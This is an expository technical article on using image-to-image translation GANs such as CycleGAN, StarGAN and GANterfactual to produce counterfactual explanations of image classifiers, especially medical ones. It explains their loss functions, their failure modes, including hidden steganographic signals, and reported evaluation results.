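# Image-to-image translation GANs as counterfactual explainers of image classifiers

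## What a counterfactual image is meant to explain

An image-to-image translation network is a neural network that turns a picture of one kind into a matching picture of another kind, for example by replacing the horse in a photograph with a zebra. Since about 2020, researchers have used these networks to explain image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes. They translate a picture from one class into another, check that the classifier's decision changes, and present the difference between the two pictures as a reason for the decision. Much of this work concerns medical and biological images, where a classifier may be accurate even though its users do not know which property of the tissue its output depends on.

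### Scores and heatmaps

A digital image is an array of numbers, with one per pixel in a grey image and three per pixel in a colour image. The classifier being explained, usually called f, converts that array into one score for each class. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) represents these scores as numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. For example, a chest X-ray might score 0.93 for pneumonia and 0.07 for healthy, so the prediction would be pneumonia. The scores don't show why pneumonia scored higher, and the classifier's learned weights, often millions of them, have no individual meaning that a doctor could interpret.

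The usual remedy is a saliency heatmap. An attribution map scores each pixel for its contribution to the decision, and the heatmap shows these scores as colours over the image. The simplest version colours each pixel by how much the class score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a method common in medical papers, works on a coarser grid. It uses the gradients at the network's final convolutional layer, a late stage whose values still correspond to positions in the picture.

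Heatmaps are easy to read, and *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for computer vision, counts this among their main strengths. On a chest X-ray, anyone can see whether the red patch lies on the lung or on a corner of the film. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, and found that 93% were wholly or partly centred on the lungs and chest, and that 9% put visible weight on artefacts.

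A heatmap shows which area of an image influenced the classifier, but not which property of that area mattered. Pneumonia appears on an X-ray mainly as opacity, a cloudy whitening of the lung. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022), which explains a pneumonia classifier with translated images, points out that opacity is a matter of texture, which a map of important areas does not convey well. Suppose the heatmap is red over the lower left lung. The classifier may be responding to the cloudy texture there, the average brightness of the region, a blurred edge of the heart, or a wire that happens to cross it, and any of these could produce much the same red patch. *EpistoNet*, a study of COVID-19 detection, presents Grad-CAM maps that are red over the lungs and describes it as "obvious that our model is focusing on lung opacities". The maps support the claim that the model is focusing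 on the lungs, but that it is focusing on opacities is an inference, perhaps a good one given what the disease looks like, which a radiologist could have made without the maps.

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows one photograph of a dog with two heatmaps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The heatmaps look essentially the same, so they don't show how the evidence for a husky differs from the evidence for a flute. Rudin adds that papers tend to print only the map for the correct class, so readers rarely notice this problem. Heatmaps may also depend less on the classifier than one would hope. *xAI-CV* cites work in which many methods gave similar heatmaps even after the experimenters had randomised the network's weights.

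### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output. If a bank's model refuses a loan, for example, the explanation might be that it would have approved the loan had the applicant had $1,000 less debt. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave this idea the form that most later work adopts. It defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score p′ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed constant. The best explanation changes as little as possible, and so describes what the paper, borrowing a phrase from philosophy, calls the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs.

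A counterfactual image applies this idea to pictures. It is an altered version of an input image that the classifier assigns to a different class. The prediction must change, which recent papers call validity, and the altered image must stay close to the original, which they call proximity. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) also lists plausibility, meaning that the altered image should still look like a real image of its type. For the X-ray, a good counterfactual would show the same chest, with the same ribs and posture, but with a clear lower left lung and a prediction of "healthy". Comparing the two images shows what was in the red patch as well as where the patch was.

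In a passage about discrimination, Wachter and colleagues discuss what a single counterfactual can prove. If the closest counterfactual for a person changes that person's race, then the decision about that person depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the decision's dependencies. The same holds for images. If an edit that clears the lung changes the prediction, several other edits might have changed it too. And if an edit changes a dozen properties at once, the new prediction shows only that f depends on at least one of them.

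### Why searching over pixels fails

Wachter and colleagues also turned the definition into a calculation. Let x be the original input, x′ the candidate counterfactual, y′ the output one would like to obtain, and d a measure of distance. The counterfactual is the solution of

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The first term is large when the classifier's output is far from the target, and the second is large when x′ is far from x. λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. In practice one solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. The gradient method that ordinarily adjusts a network's weights to fit its data here adjusts the input, while the weights of f stay fixed. For d they suggest adding up the absolute change in each variable, divided by how much that variable typically varies in the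 data, because minimizing this distance tends to leave most variables unchanged. Different random starting points can lead to different solutions, which they treat as an advantage because a person may want several options.

One of their examples is a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. With only three inputs, the counterfactual can be stated in a sentence that anyone can judge. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) note in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has roughly 200,000 inputs. For an image of that size, the same calculation tends to return an image that looks identical to the original.

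Such images have been familiar since Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to a picture could alter a network's prediction almost at will. In these adversarial examples, as they called them, a picture that any human would still call a panda gets some other label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why this is so easy. A linear classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If every value shifts by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, every shift pushes the total in the same direction. If the weights have average size m, the total moves by εmn, so the change in the output grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than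 ε.

If ε is 0.007 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and the average weight is 0.01, the total moves by about 0.0002 with three inputs. With the 196,608 values of a 256 by 256 colour image, it moves by almost 14, enough to take a two-class score from about 0.001 to about 0.999. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. With an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. In a simpler test, they trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% after a larger shift of 0.25 per pixel, although people can still read digits altered by that much. The added pattern bore no recognisable relation to the shapes of 3s and 7s.

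An adversarial example is an excellent solution to the formula, because the output reaches the target and the distance is tiny. It is also faithful to the classifier in a narrow sense, since f does respond to that pattern of faint shifts. But no one can learn anything from looking at it. Wachter and colleagues anticipated this problem, remarking that adversarial perturbations are counterfactuals under another name, and that whether a solution comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the starting point. They thought counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for pictures until researchers had a better description of what real images are like.

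Changing the distance measure does not help much. Goldwasser and Hooker observe that a penalty allowing only a few pixels to change would rule out a simple change of lighting, which alters every pixel a little. Another option is to train the classifier to resist adversarial examples, but Oueslati and colleagues note that robust classifiers are often markedly less accurate, and a retrained classifier is not the one that needed explaining. The remaining option is to restrict the search to realistic images, which requires a model of what realistic images look like.

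### Learning realism from two sets of images

A generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, is one way to get such a model. It consists of a generator network, which outputs images, and a discriminator network, which receives a real or generated image and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the pair to a counterfeiter and the police. Each training step adjusts the discriminator to raise its output for a batch of real images and lower it for a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the generator to raise the discriminator's output for generated images. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic images to pass as real. In the ideal case, training ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for every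 image. Actual training often stops well short of this, and some generators end up producing only a few kinds of image.

As the tutorial describes it, the generator's training objective does not refer directly to the real images, so the generator learns about them only through the discriminator.

The first GANs generated images from random noise, but a counterfactual explanation has to start from a particular image, so it needs a generator that takes an image as input. Training one would be simple with matched pairs, but for most classes no pairs exist. For example, the same chest can't be X-rayed at the same moment with and without pneumonia. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only two unpaired collections, such as pictures of horses and pictures of zebras. A discriminator learns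 what the zebra pictures look like, and the generator learns to turn horse pictures into images that pass as zebra pictures. The generator could do this by turning each horse into an arbitrary zebra in an unrelated landscape, so CycleGAN adds cycle consistency, the requirement that translating an image to the other class and back returns the original.

A classifier's training data already come as the kind of image collections a translation network learns from, one per class. Mertes and colleagues also noticed that translating images resembles generating counterfactual ones. A translation network should change only the features that distinguish one collection from the other, much as a counterfactual image should change only those that matter for the classifier's decision.

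In 2020, Narayanaswamy and colleagues used CycleGAN to explain classifiers, and Singla and colleagues trained a GAN that takes the desired change in the classifier's output as one of its inputs. Eckstein's and Mertes's groups followed within two years. Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from it in many small steps, have since taken over much of the field. Oueslati and colleagues describe them as the standard and GANs as often unstable to train, and *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats diffusion as a major direction for counterfactual images. *CounterFlow* (2026) uses flow matching, a newer relative of diffusion. In medical imaging, however, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) still calls image-to-image translation with generative models "a dominant line of work".

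### Class difference and classifier reliance

The two tasks are similar but not identical. A class difference is any property whose distribution differs between the two sets of training images, whether or not the classifier uses it. Classifier reliance means that the classifier's output depends on a property, which can be shown by changing only that property and checking whether the output changes. A discriminator that compares the two sets learns class differences, and its training does not involve the classifier f.

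Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a mobile machine that prints the word "portable" on the film. The pneumonia images will then have cloudier lungs than the healthy ones and will carry the word more often. A translation network that turns healthy images into pneumonia images may well add both features, since a missing word would make a fake easier for the discriminator to detect. Suppose also that the classifier f depends only on the word. The translated image changes the prediction, as a counterfactual should, but a doctor who compares the two images sees the lungs cloud over and concludes that f detects pneumonia. To find the mistake, someone would have to add the word without the clouding, then the clouding without the word, and run f on each image. Rudin recounts a similar real case, in which Zech and colleagues discovered that their X-ray network was picking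 up on the word "portable".

The method's developers knew of the problem. Eckstein and colleagues write that their translated pairs are already useful for visualising "data-intrinsic class differences", and then add a separate procedure to find out which of those differences f uses. Mertes and colleagues argue that an ordinary CycleGAN trained on the two classes without input from the classifier does not explain the classifier at all. This is true even if the classifier is perfectly accurate, because some of the features that define a class may be redundant. If cloudy lungs and the printed word always occurred together, f could classify every image correctly from either one.

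## How CycleGAN and StarGAN translate an image from one class to another

An ordinary CycleGAN trains without the classifier f, so what it changes in a picture depends only on its training images, its losses and the design of its networks. A loss is a number that measures how far a network's output is from meeting a requirement, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. CycleGAN adds several losses together because each one alone leaves part of the translation unconstrained.

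### The losses of CycleGAN

CycleGAN uses two sets of training images, X and Y, for example healthy chest X-rays and X-rays with pneumonia. It has two generators. G turns an image x from X into one that should pass as a member of Y, and H, which Zhu and colleagues call F, goes from Y to X. It also has two discriminators. D_Y distinguishes real images in Y from the outputs of G, and D_X does the same for real images in X and the outputs of H.

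The adversarial loss for G and D_Y is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G,D_Y)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[\log D_Y(y)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\log\bigl(1-D_Y(G(x))\bigr)\bigr].$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over the training images, and D_Y outputs the probability that an image is real. The expression equals about −0.21 if D_Y gives every real pneumonia image 0.9 and every generated one 0.1, but about −1.39 if D_Y cannot distinguish them and outputs 0.5 for every image. Training adjusts D_Y to raise this value and G to lower it, and H and D_X are trained with a matching expression. In practice, Zhu and colleagues replace the logarithms with squared errors, which they found made training more stable.

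This loss makes the outputs of G, taken together, resemble the images in Y. It doesn't tie any particular output to its input, because D_Y never receives x together with G(x).

The cycle-consistency loss supplies part of the missing link:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G,H)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\lVert H(G(x))-x\rVert_1\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[\lVert G(H(y))-y\rVert_1\bigr].$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute pixel differences between two images. If G turned two different chest images into the same image, H could not recover both, so this loss penalises G for discarding information. But the loss only requires G(x) to contain enough information to rebuild x, and G(x) can do that without looking like x.

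Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that the two losses together still don't single out one translation. Let φ be an operation that rearranges the images of X without changing their overall distribution. Mirroring would be one, in a collection where each image and its mirror image are equally common. Start from a pair G and H that satisfies both losses perfectly. Now apply φ before G, and undo φ after H. The outputs have the same distributions as before, and the round trip still works, since

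$$\varphi^{-1}\bigl(H(G(\varphi(x)))\bigr)=\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x))=x.$$

Both losses stay at their minimum, even though x is now translated to a different image. This also happens in practice. Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. Copying the input was the obvious solution, but the network learned to swap digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s.

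Zhu and colleagues met a milder version of this when they translated Monet's paintings into photographs, because the generator often turned daytime scenes into sunsets. They added an identity loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}(G,H)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[\lVert G(y)-y\rVert_1\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\lVert H(x)-x\rVert_1\bigr].$$

The identity loss penalizes G for any change it makes to an image that already belongs to Y. This discourages G from tinting every image it receives, but it does not directly limit what G does to images of X, whose translations serve as explanations.

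The full objective is

$$\min_{G,H}\;\max_{D_X,D_Y}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G,D_Y)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(H,D_X)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}.$$

Zhu and colleagues set λ to 10. For their pneumonia images, Mertes and colleagues set λ to 10 and μ to 1, and added a classifier loss that penalises the generators when f does not assign the output to the target class.

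### One training step

In an example with a healthy X-ray x and a pneumonia X-ray y from an unrelated patient, G turns x into G(x), perhaps by clouding the lower left lung, and H turns G(x) back into a healthy-looking image. If D_Y gives G(x) a score of 0.2, the adversarial part of the loss, using squared errors, is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the round trip changes each pixel by 0.03 on average and the program averages over pixels, the cycle part is 10 × 0.03 = 0.3. G also receives y, and if it changes y by 0.02 per pixel, this adds an identity part of 0.02. The program repeats the three calculations in the other direction, starting from y.

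The program then calculates how much each weight in G and H contributed to the total loss and adjusts each one slightly to reduce that loss, while the discriminators stay fixed. Most of the loss in this example comes from the adversarial part, so the update mainly makes the clouding more convincing, as long as H can still undo it.

The next step updates the discriminators. If D_Y scores the real image y at 0.8 and a generated image at 0.3, its loss is (0.8 − 1)² + 0.3² = 0.13, and the update adjusts its weights to lower that loss. Zhu and colleagues draw the generated image from a store of 50 earlier outputs, because training against only the newest ones can make the networks oscillate. They train for 200 passes through the data.

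### One generator for many classes

A CycleGAN translates between two classes, so covering every pair among k classes takes k(k − 1)/2 CycleGANs. Eckstein and colleagues trained 15 to cover the six classes in their images of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. A thousand classes would require 499,500, and they accept that their method is not feasible for problems with many classes. In *Counterfactual Explanation of Brain Activity Classifiers Using Image-To-Image Transfer*, Matsui, Taki and colleagues (2022) adapted StarGAN instead of training the 21 CycleGANs that their brain-activity maps from seven tasks would have required.

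StarGAN (Choi et al., 2017) has one generator and one discriminator for all classes. The generator takes an image x and a label c for the target class, and outputs the translated image G(x, c). The label is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the position of the target class. Each number in the list is given to the network as an extra image channel with that value at every pixel. During training, the program picks target classes at random, so the generator trains on every translation.

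The discriminator has two outputs. D_src judges whether the image is real or generated, and D_cls gives a probability for each class. Real images, whose true class c′ is known, train the class output, and the class output in turn trains the generator:

$$\mathcal{L}^{r}_{\text{cls}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,c'}\bigl[-\log D_{\text{cls}}(c'\mid x)\bigr],\qquad \mathcal{L}^{f}_{\text{cls}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\bigl[-\log D_{\text{cls}}(c\mid G(x,c))\bigr].$$

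The generator's classification loss is 0.69 when D_cls gives the target class a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. StarGAN needs this loss because D_src measures only whether an image looks real. Without it, a generator could return the input unchanged for any target label.

A reconstruction loss takes over the role of cycle consistency, with the same generator making both journeys:

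$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,c,c'}\bigl[\lVert x-G(G(x,c),c')\rVert_1\bigr].$$

The generator minimises the sum of the adversarial loss, the classification loss with weight 1 and the reconstruction loss with weight 10. Choi and colleagues use the Wasserstein version of the adversarial loss, in which D_src outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. The loss compares the average scores of real and generated images, and a penalty limits how steeply the score changes between these images.

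D_cls learns from the training labels alongside the generator and is separate from f, the classifier being explained. It may rely on different properties than f does, so a low classification loss does not show how f responds to the translated image. Matsui and colleagues added a separate loss for f.

Choi and colleagues compared the two designs on photographs of faces with eight expressions, translating a neutral face into each of the other seven. CycleGAN needed 14 generators with 52.6 million weights each, while StarGAN needed one with 53.2 million. A separately trained classifier misclassified the intended expression in 6.0% of CycleGAN's images and 2.1% of StarGAN's. Choi and colleagues suggest that StarGAN benefited from more data. There were about 500 images per expression, so each CycleGAN, trained on two expressions, could learn from only 1,000 images, while StarGAN learned from all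 4,000. This advantage could also matter in medicine, where some classes are rare.

StarGAN always produces the same output for a given image and target class. *StarGAN v2* (Choi, Uh and colleagues, 2019) replaced the label with a style code, a list of numbers that describes one way an image in the class can look. A mapping network produces style codes from random noise, and a style encoder extracts them from a reference image. The generator can therefore turn one cat into many different dogs, or give it the look of the dog in a reference image. One added loss requires the encoder to recover the style code from the output, so the generator has to use the code. Another rewards the generator for larger differences between outputs made with different codes.

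Producing several outputs per input could help explain a classifier, since its decision can usually be changed in more than one way. But StarGAN v2's reward for diversity encourages large edits, such as replacing whole hairstyles in photographs of celebrities. Its cycle loss also restrains such edits less than CycleGAN's does, because it reconstructs the original image using a style code taken from that image. The code can restore the original hairstyle even if the translated image contains no information about it.

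### Why the changes tend to be small

A counterfactual image should differ from the original as little as possible, yet none of these losses compares x with G(x). The adversarial losses compare collections of images, the cycle loss compares x with its reconstruction, and the identity loss applies to images that already belong to the target class. For example, left and right eyes are roughly mirror images, so a generator could flip every healthy retinal photograph while adding signs of disease, and the other generator could flip it back. In a collection with equal numbers of left and right eyes, the flip would not raise the adversarial or cycle losses, but the original and translated images would differ across the whole retina.

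A penalty on the distance between x and G(x) is easy to add, and SimGAN, an earlier translation method, has one. Moriakov and colleagues tested such a term, which they also call an identity loss, on two types of brain MRI scan. Without it, the loss was 0.83 for their network's translations and 1.01 for the same translations flipped left to right. The flipped images scored nearly as well even though they matched the true scans far worse. With the penalty at a weight of 10, the losses were 0.46 and 2.31. Eckstein and colleagues deliberately left out any such penalty. They argue that it conflicts with the goal of changing the class, so the result is a compromise between the two. They relied instead on the generator's design to keep changes small.

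The generators of CycleGAN and StarGAN consist mostly of residual blocks. A residual block computes a correction v(x) and outputs x + v(x), so if the correction is zero, the block passes on its input unchanged. Training normally starts from very small random weights, so each block nearly copies its input at first, and the network tends to settle on a solution close to that starting point. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (De Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari, 2019) shows the effect of the starting weights on a toy problem with clouds of points. CycleGAN matched the points correctly when the initial weights had a spread of 0.01, but not when they had a spread of 1, although the losses were the same. The tendency to make small changes therefore comes from the architecture and its starting weights, and a different network with the same losses may not share it.

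The smallest change can miss what distinguishes two classes. De Bézenac and colleagues built one set of images with 0s on the left or 1s on the right, and another with 0s on the right or 1s on the left. Either changing the digit or moving it translates an image from one set to the other. CycleGAN changed the digit and kept its position in 99.9% of test images, and it never moved the digit. Someone who saw only these translations would conclude that the sets differ in the digit's shape, but they differ in how shape and position are combined.

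CycleGAN's residual blocks work on a version of the image that earlier layers have shrunk to a quarter of its width and height, so fine detail can get lost. In *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) therefore added a direct path from input to output for their retinal photographs. This path is a 1×1 convolution, which computes each output pixel from only the colour values of the same input pixel. The network can use it to copy every blood vessel at full sharpness, so the other layers only have to supply the changes. They report that the network quickly learned to copy and then picked up subtle differences between the classes.

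The discriminator also affects the size of the changes. Zhu and colleagues use a patch discriminator, which judges overlapping squares of 70 by 70 pixels separately. It can detect unrealistic texture anywhere but cannot check how parts further apart are arranged, so training does little to make the generator rearrange them. One patch covers almost a third of a 128 by 128 synapse image from Eckstein and colleagues but about 2% of a 512 by 512 X-ray, so the discriminator's view is much more local in the X-ray. Choi, Uh and colleagues observed a related effect in faces. The original StarGAN only applied make-up, but after they replaced its discriminator with one that has a separate real-or-fake output for each class, the generator began to alter the overall structure of the face.

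### Failed translations and hidden information

The tendencies that keep changes small also limit which classes a network can translate. Zhu and colleagues had good results where classes differed in colour and texture, as horses and zebras do, but little success where the shape had to change. When they tried to turn dogs into cats, their network made only minimal changes. Eckstein and colleagues likewise expect nothing useful from translating a mouse into a tree. This limitation matters for explanation even when the classes look alike. If a disease both enlarges a structure and roughens its texture, a network may change only the texture, and the explanation would omit the enlargement whether or not f relies on it.

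Another failure is mode collapse, in which a generator produces the same output, or a few kinds of output, for many different inputs. Zhu and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained CycleGAN without the cycle loss to translate street photographs into label maps, which colour each pixel by the type of object it shows. The network returned the same map for every photograph. That map still had 53% of pixels right, presumably because street scenes have similar layouts, while the full CycleGAN had 58% right. Averaged over types of object, the map's accuracy was only 11%, against 22% for the full CycleGAN. Partial collapse is harder to notice. A generator that has learned only one form of pneumonia may produce convincing images, but Eckstein and colleagues warn that features of the other forms would then never appear in the explanations.

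A cycle loss ought to prevent complete collapse, since H cannot rebuild different inputs from identical outputs, but outputs that look identical to a person may still differ. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (steganography is hiding a message inside something innocuous, such as a picture), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One photograph showed a white roof with black dots. The generated map was plain grey at that spot, yet the second generator put the dots back exactly where they had been. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast, a fine pattern appeared in areas that had looked blank.

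They then added noise to the map before translating it back. Noise of about 3 steps on a 256-step brightness scale, too faint to see, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied over distances of two pixels or more, did little harm. The second generator evidently got most of its information from the faint pattern and little from the visible map.

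Chu and colleagues attribute this to the photographs being more varied than the maps. Many photographs, with different roofs and trees, correspond to the same map, so a map with no hidden information can't contain all the detail that the cycle loss requires the second generator to restore. During training, the first generator learns to add faint patterns that, much like an adversarial example, make the second generator output a particular photograph. The second generator also becomes more sensitive to such patterns as training continues.

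Medical classes can have the same imbalance. Turning a diseased retina into a healthy one removes its lesions, and a healthy retina can't visibly show how many there were or where they lay. The cycle loss then rewards the generator for hiding that information in the translated image. A low cycle loss is therefore weak evidence that the visible content of an image has survived translation. The difference between the original and the translated image may also include patterns unrelated to the class, and these may appear in unexpected places. When Chu and colleagues pasted a tree into a photograph, the generated map changed far beyond the tree. Since classifiers also respond to faint patterns, a hidden signal might change the prediction of f. As their noise test suggests, one can check for this by adding a little noise to the translated image, too little to change f's predictions for real images.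 If this brings back the original prediction, the visible change was probably not enough to alter the decision.

Chu and colleagues propose giving the map an extra channel to hold the missing information, so that the network doesn't need to hide it in the picture. *StegoGAN* (2024), a later method for a related problem, aims to stop a network from adding realistic but spurious details when the target images contain things that have no counterpart in the source.

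## Keeping the classifier out of training or putting it into the loss

Narayanaswamy and colleagues kept the classifier out of their translation network's training because of the faint patterns that Chu and colleagues had found in CycleGAN's street maps. They trained the generators and discriminators on retinal photographs with and without a disease, and used the classifier, a separate network trained on the same photographs, only afterwards as a check. They argue that if the classifier's output had been part of the loss, the generator could have encoded class information directly in the image. It might have learned to add a faint speckle that pushes the classifier's output towards "healthy", and the classifier's part of the loss would have rewarded the speckle as much as a convincing repair of the retina.

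Mertes and colleagues argue that a CycleGAN cannot explain a classifier it was trained without, so their method, GANterfactual, puts the classifier into the loss.

### The classifier as an outside check

Narayanaswamy and colleagues measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5. A translation that swapped the two classes perfectly would turn an AUC of 0.85 into 0.15. On 200 photographs, the AUC fell from 0.804 to 0.374 after one translation and to 0.106 after four successive translations in the same direction.

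The generators had no feedback from this classifier, so any speckle that fooled it would have done so by coincidence. The drop is therefore good evidence that the translation alters something the classifier relies on, though it doesn't identify which alteration matters. The design also doesn't guarantee a drop. Narayanaswamy and colleagues point out that the translation model and the classifier aren't explicitly linked and "may not agree", so they treat the check as a critical part of the method.

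Eckstein and colleagues also train their CycleGANs without the classifier, but then use it as a filter. They run f on every translated image and discard the pair if the score for the target class is below 0.8, so every remaining image is a valid counterfactual. But the filter has no effect on how the generator makes images. If f relies on a property that the generator rarely alters, few pairs will survive, and those few may not be typical.

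### GANterfactual's classifier loss

Let f return two probabilities for an image, the first for class X (healthy) and the second for class Y (pneumonia). As before, G translates from X to Y and H from Y to X. The classifier loss of Mertes and colleagues is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}}(G,H,f)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\lVert f(G(x))-(0,1)\rVert_2^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[\lVert f(H(y))-(1,0)\rVert_2^2\bigr].$$

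The squared double bars with a subscript 2 mean the sum of the squared differences. If f gives a translated healthy X-ray a pneumonia probability of 0.3, the loss is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. At 0.51 the prediction has already changed, but the loss is still 0.48, so training keeps pushing the image further into the new class. Mertes and colleagues wanted this because their explanations were for people without medical training, and they preferred pronounced changes. They note that a target such as (0.49, 0.51) would keep the images closer to the point where the prediction changes.

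The full objective adds this term, with a weight of 1, to the CycleGAN objective, where the cycle loss has a weight of 10 and the identity loss a weight of 1. Each training step backpropagates the loss through f to update the generator, while the weights of f stay fixed. f can have any architecture, as long as it returns class probabilities and is differentiable with respect to its input.

Mertes and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays from the pneumonia detection challenge of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). They kept the images labelled "Normal" and "Lung Opacity", treated "Lung Opacity" as pneumonia, and left out a third group with other abnormalities. After removing repeat images of the same patient, they had 14,863 X-rays. They used 10,403 of these for training and 2,972 for testing. Their classifier, a slightly modified version of the early convolutional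 network AlexNet, got 91.7% of the test images right. Better pneumonia classifiers exist, but Mertes and colleagues deliberately left theirs untuned because an explanation method should also work for wrong decisions.

They then translated the test images with GANterfactual and with an ordinary CycleGAN, and counted how often the prediction of f changed.

| Test images | Flip rate with the classifier loss | Flip rate of plain CycleGAN |
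|---|---|---|
| Healthy (1,770) | 99.77% | 34.58% |
| Pneumonia (1,202) | 87.19% | 42.43% |
| All (2,972) | 94.68% | 37.75% |

More than three in five of the plain CycleGAN's images were therefore not counterfactuals. The translations may have changed the images too little, or they may have changed the lungs visibly in ways that don't affect f's output. The flip rate can't distinguish between these two explanations.

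The generators were trained to change this classifier's output, so the 94.68% shows that the training carried over to new patients, but not that the visible change in the lungs caused the flip. Mertes and colleagues say this test isn't meant to measure how well the images explain the classifier. They do report that the lungs kept their structure while the opacity changed. Clearing an opacity proved harder than adding one, perhaps because one convincing opacity is enough to suggest pneumonia, whereas a healthy result requires the generator to remove every sign of disease that f responds to.

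### Labels and predictions in the StarGAN methods

Zhao (2020), in *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations*, started from StarGAN. The generator outputs a change, G(x, c), which the program adds to the image x to move it towards the target class c. The generator's loss has five terms, each with a weight of 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_G=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\mathcal{L}^{f}_{\text{cls}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{per}}.$$

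The first three are StarGAN's adversarial, classification and reconstruction losses. The fourth is the classifier loss, which is large when f gives the target class a low probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\bigl[-\log f(c\mid x+G(x,c))\bigr].$$

The last term adds up the absolute size of the change, both in translating the image to the target class and in translating it back. Zhao writes that without this term, the generator tends to alter the whole image.

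Zhao's method thus has two classifiers in the loss, the fixed classifier f and StarGAN's class head, D_cls, which learns from the training labels. Zhao acknowledges that their loss terms seem to do the same thing, but says the class head is meant to move the image towards the target class in general, and the loss from f is meant to make the result an explanation of f.

This makes it hard to know which of the two classifiers led to a change. In one of Zhao's examples, the generator turns a handwritten 7 into a 4 by adding a vertical stroke on the left and erasing the bar at the top. Two rival methods only added the stroke, and Zhao counts the erased bar as an advantage. But one of those rivals searches for a region whose replacement changes the prediction of f. If the stroke alone was enough to change it, the erasure may have come from the class head or the discriminator, making the image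 a better picture of a 4 but possibly a worse explanation of f.

Zhao tested the method on digits, letters and ten similar Chinese characters. The method produced about 201 explanations per second, compared with 6 to 85 for three other methods, because a trained generator needs only one pass per image. Zhao measured only speed, so the method's flip rate can't be compared with GANterfactual's. The method did less well on photographs of similar bird species.

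Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, object that the extra class head makes Zhao's explanations less specific to the model. They want the closest realistic image that f assigns to the target class, which they write as

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\lVert x-x'\rVert-\log R(x')-\log f_c(x').$$

Here R(x′) is the probability that x′ is a realistic image, and f_c(x′) is the probability that f assigns to class c. This resembles the formula of Wachter and colleagues with an added term for realism. GANMEX trains a StarGAN to approximate the solution. The real-or-fake part of the discriminator stands in for R, and f replaces the class head. StarGAN's reconstruction loss only requires that the generator can undo a change, so GANMEX adds a penalty on the difference between x and the translated image.

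They varied the weights of these terms on photographs of house numbers. With no penalty on the difference, some digits had the wrong colour or background. The reconstruction loss was not necessary, though it helped training a little. The translated images were an average distance of 3.42 from the originals, compared with 5.94 for the nearest training image of the target class.

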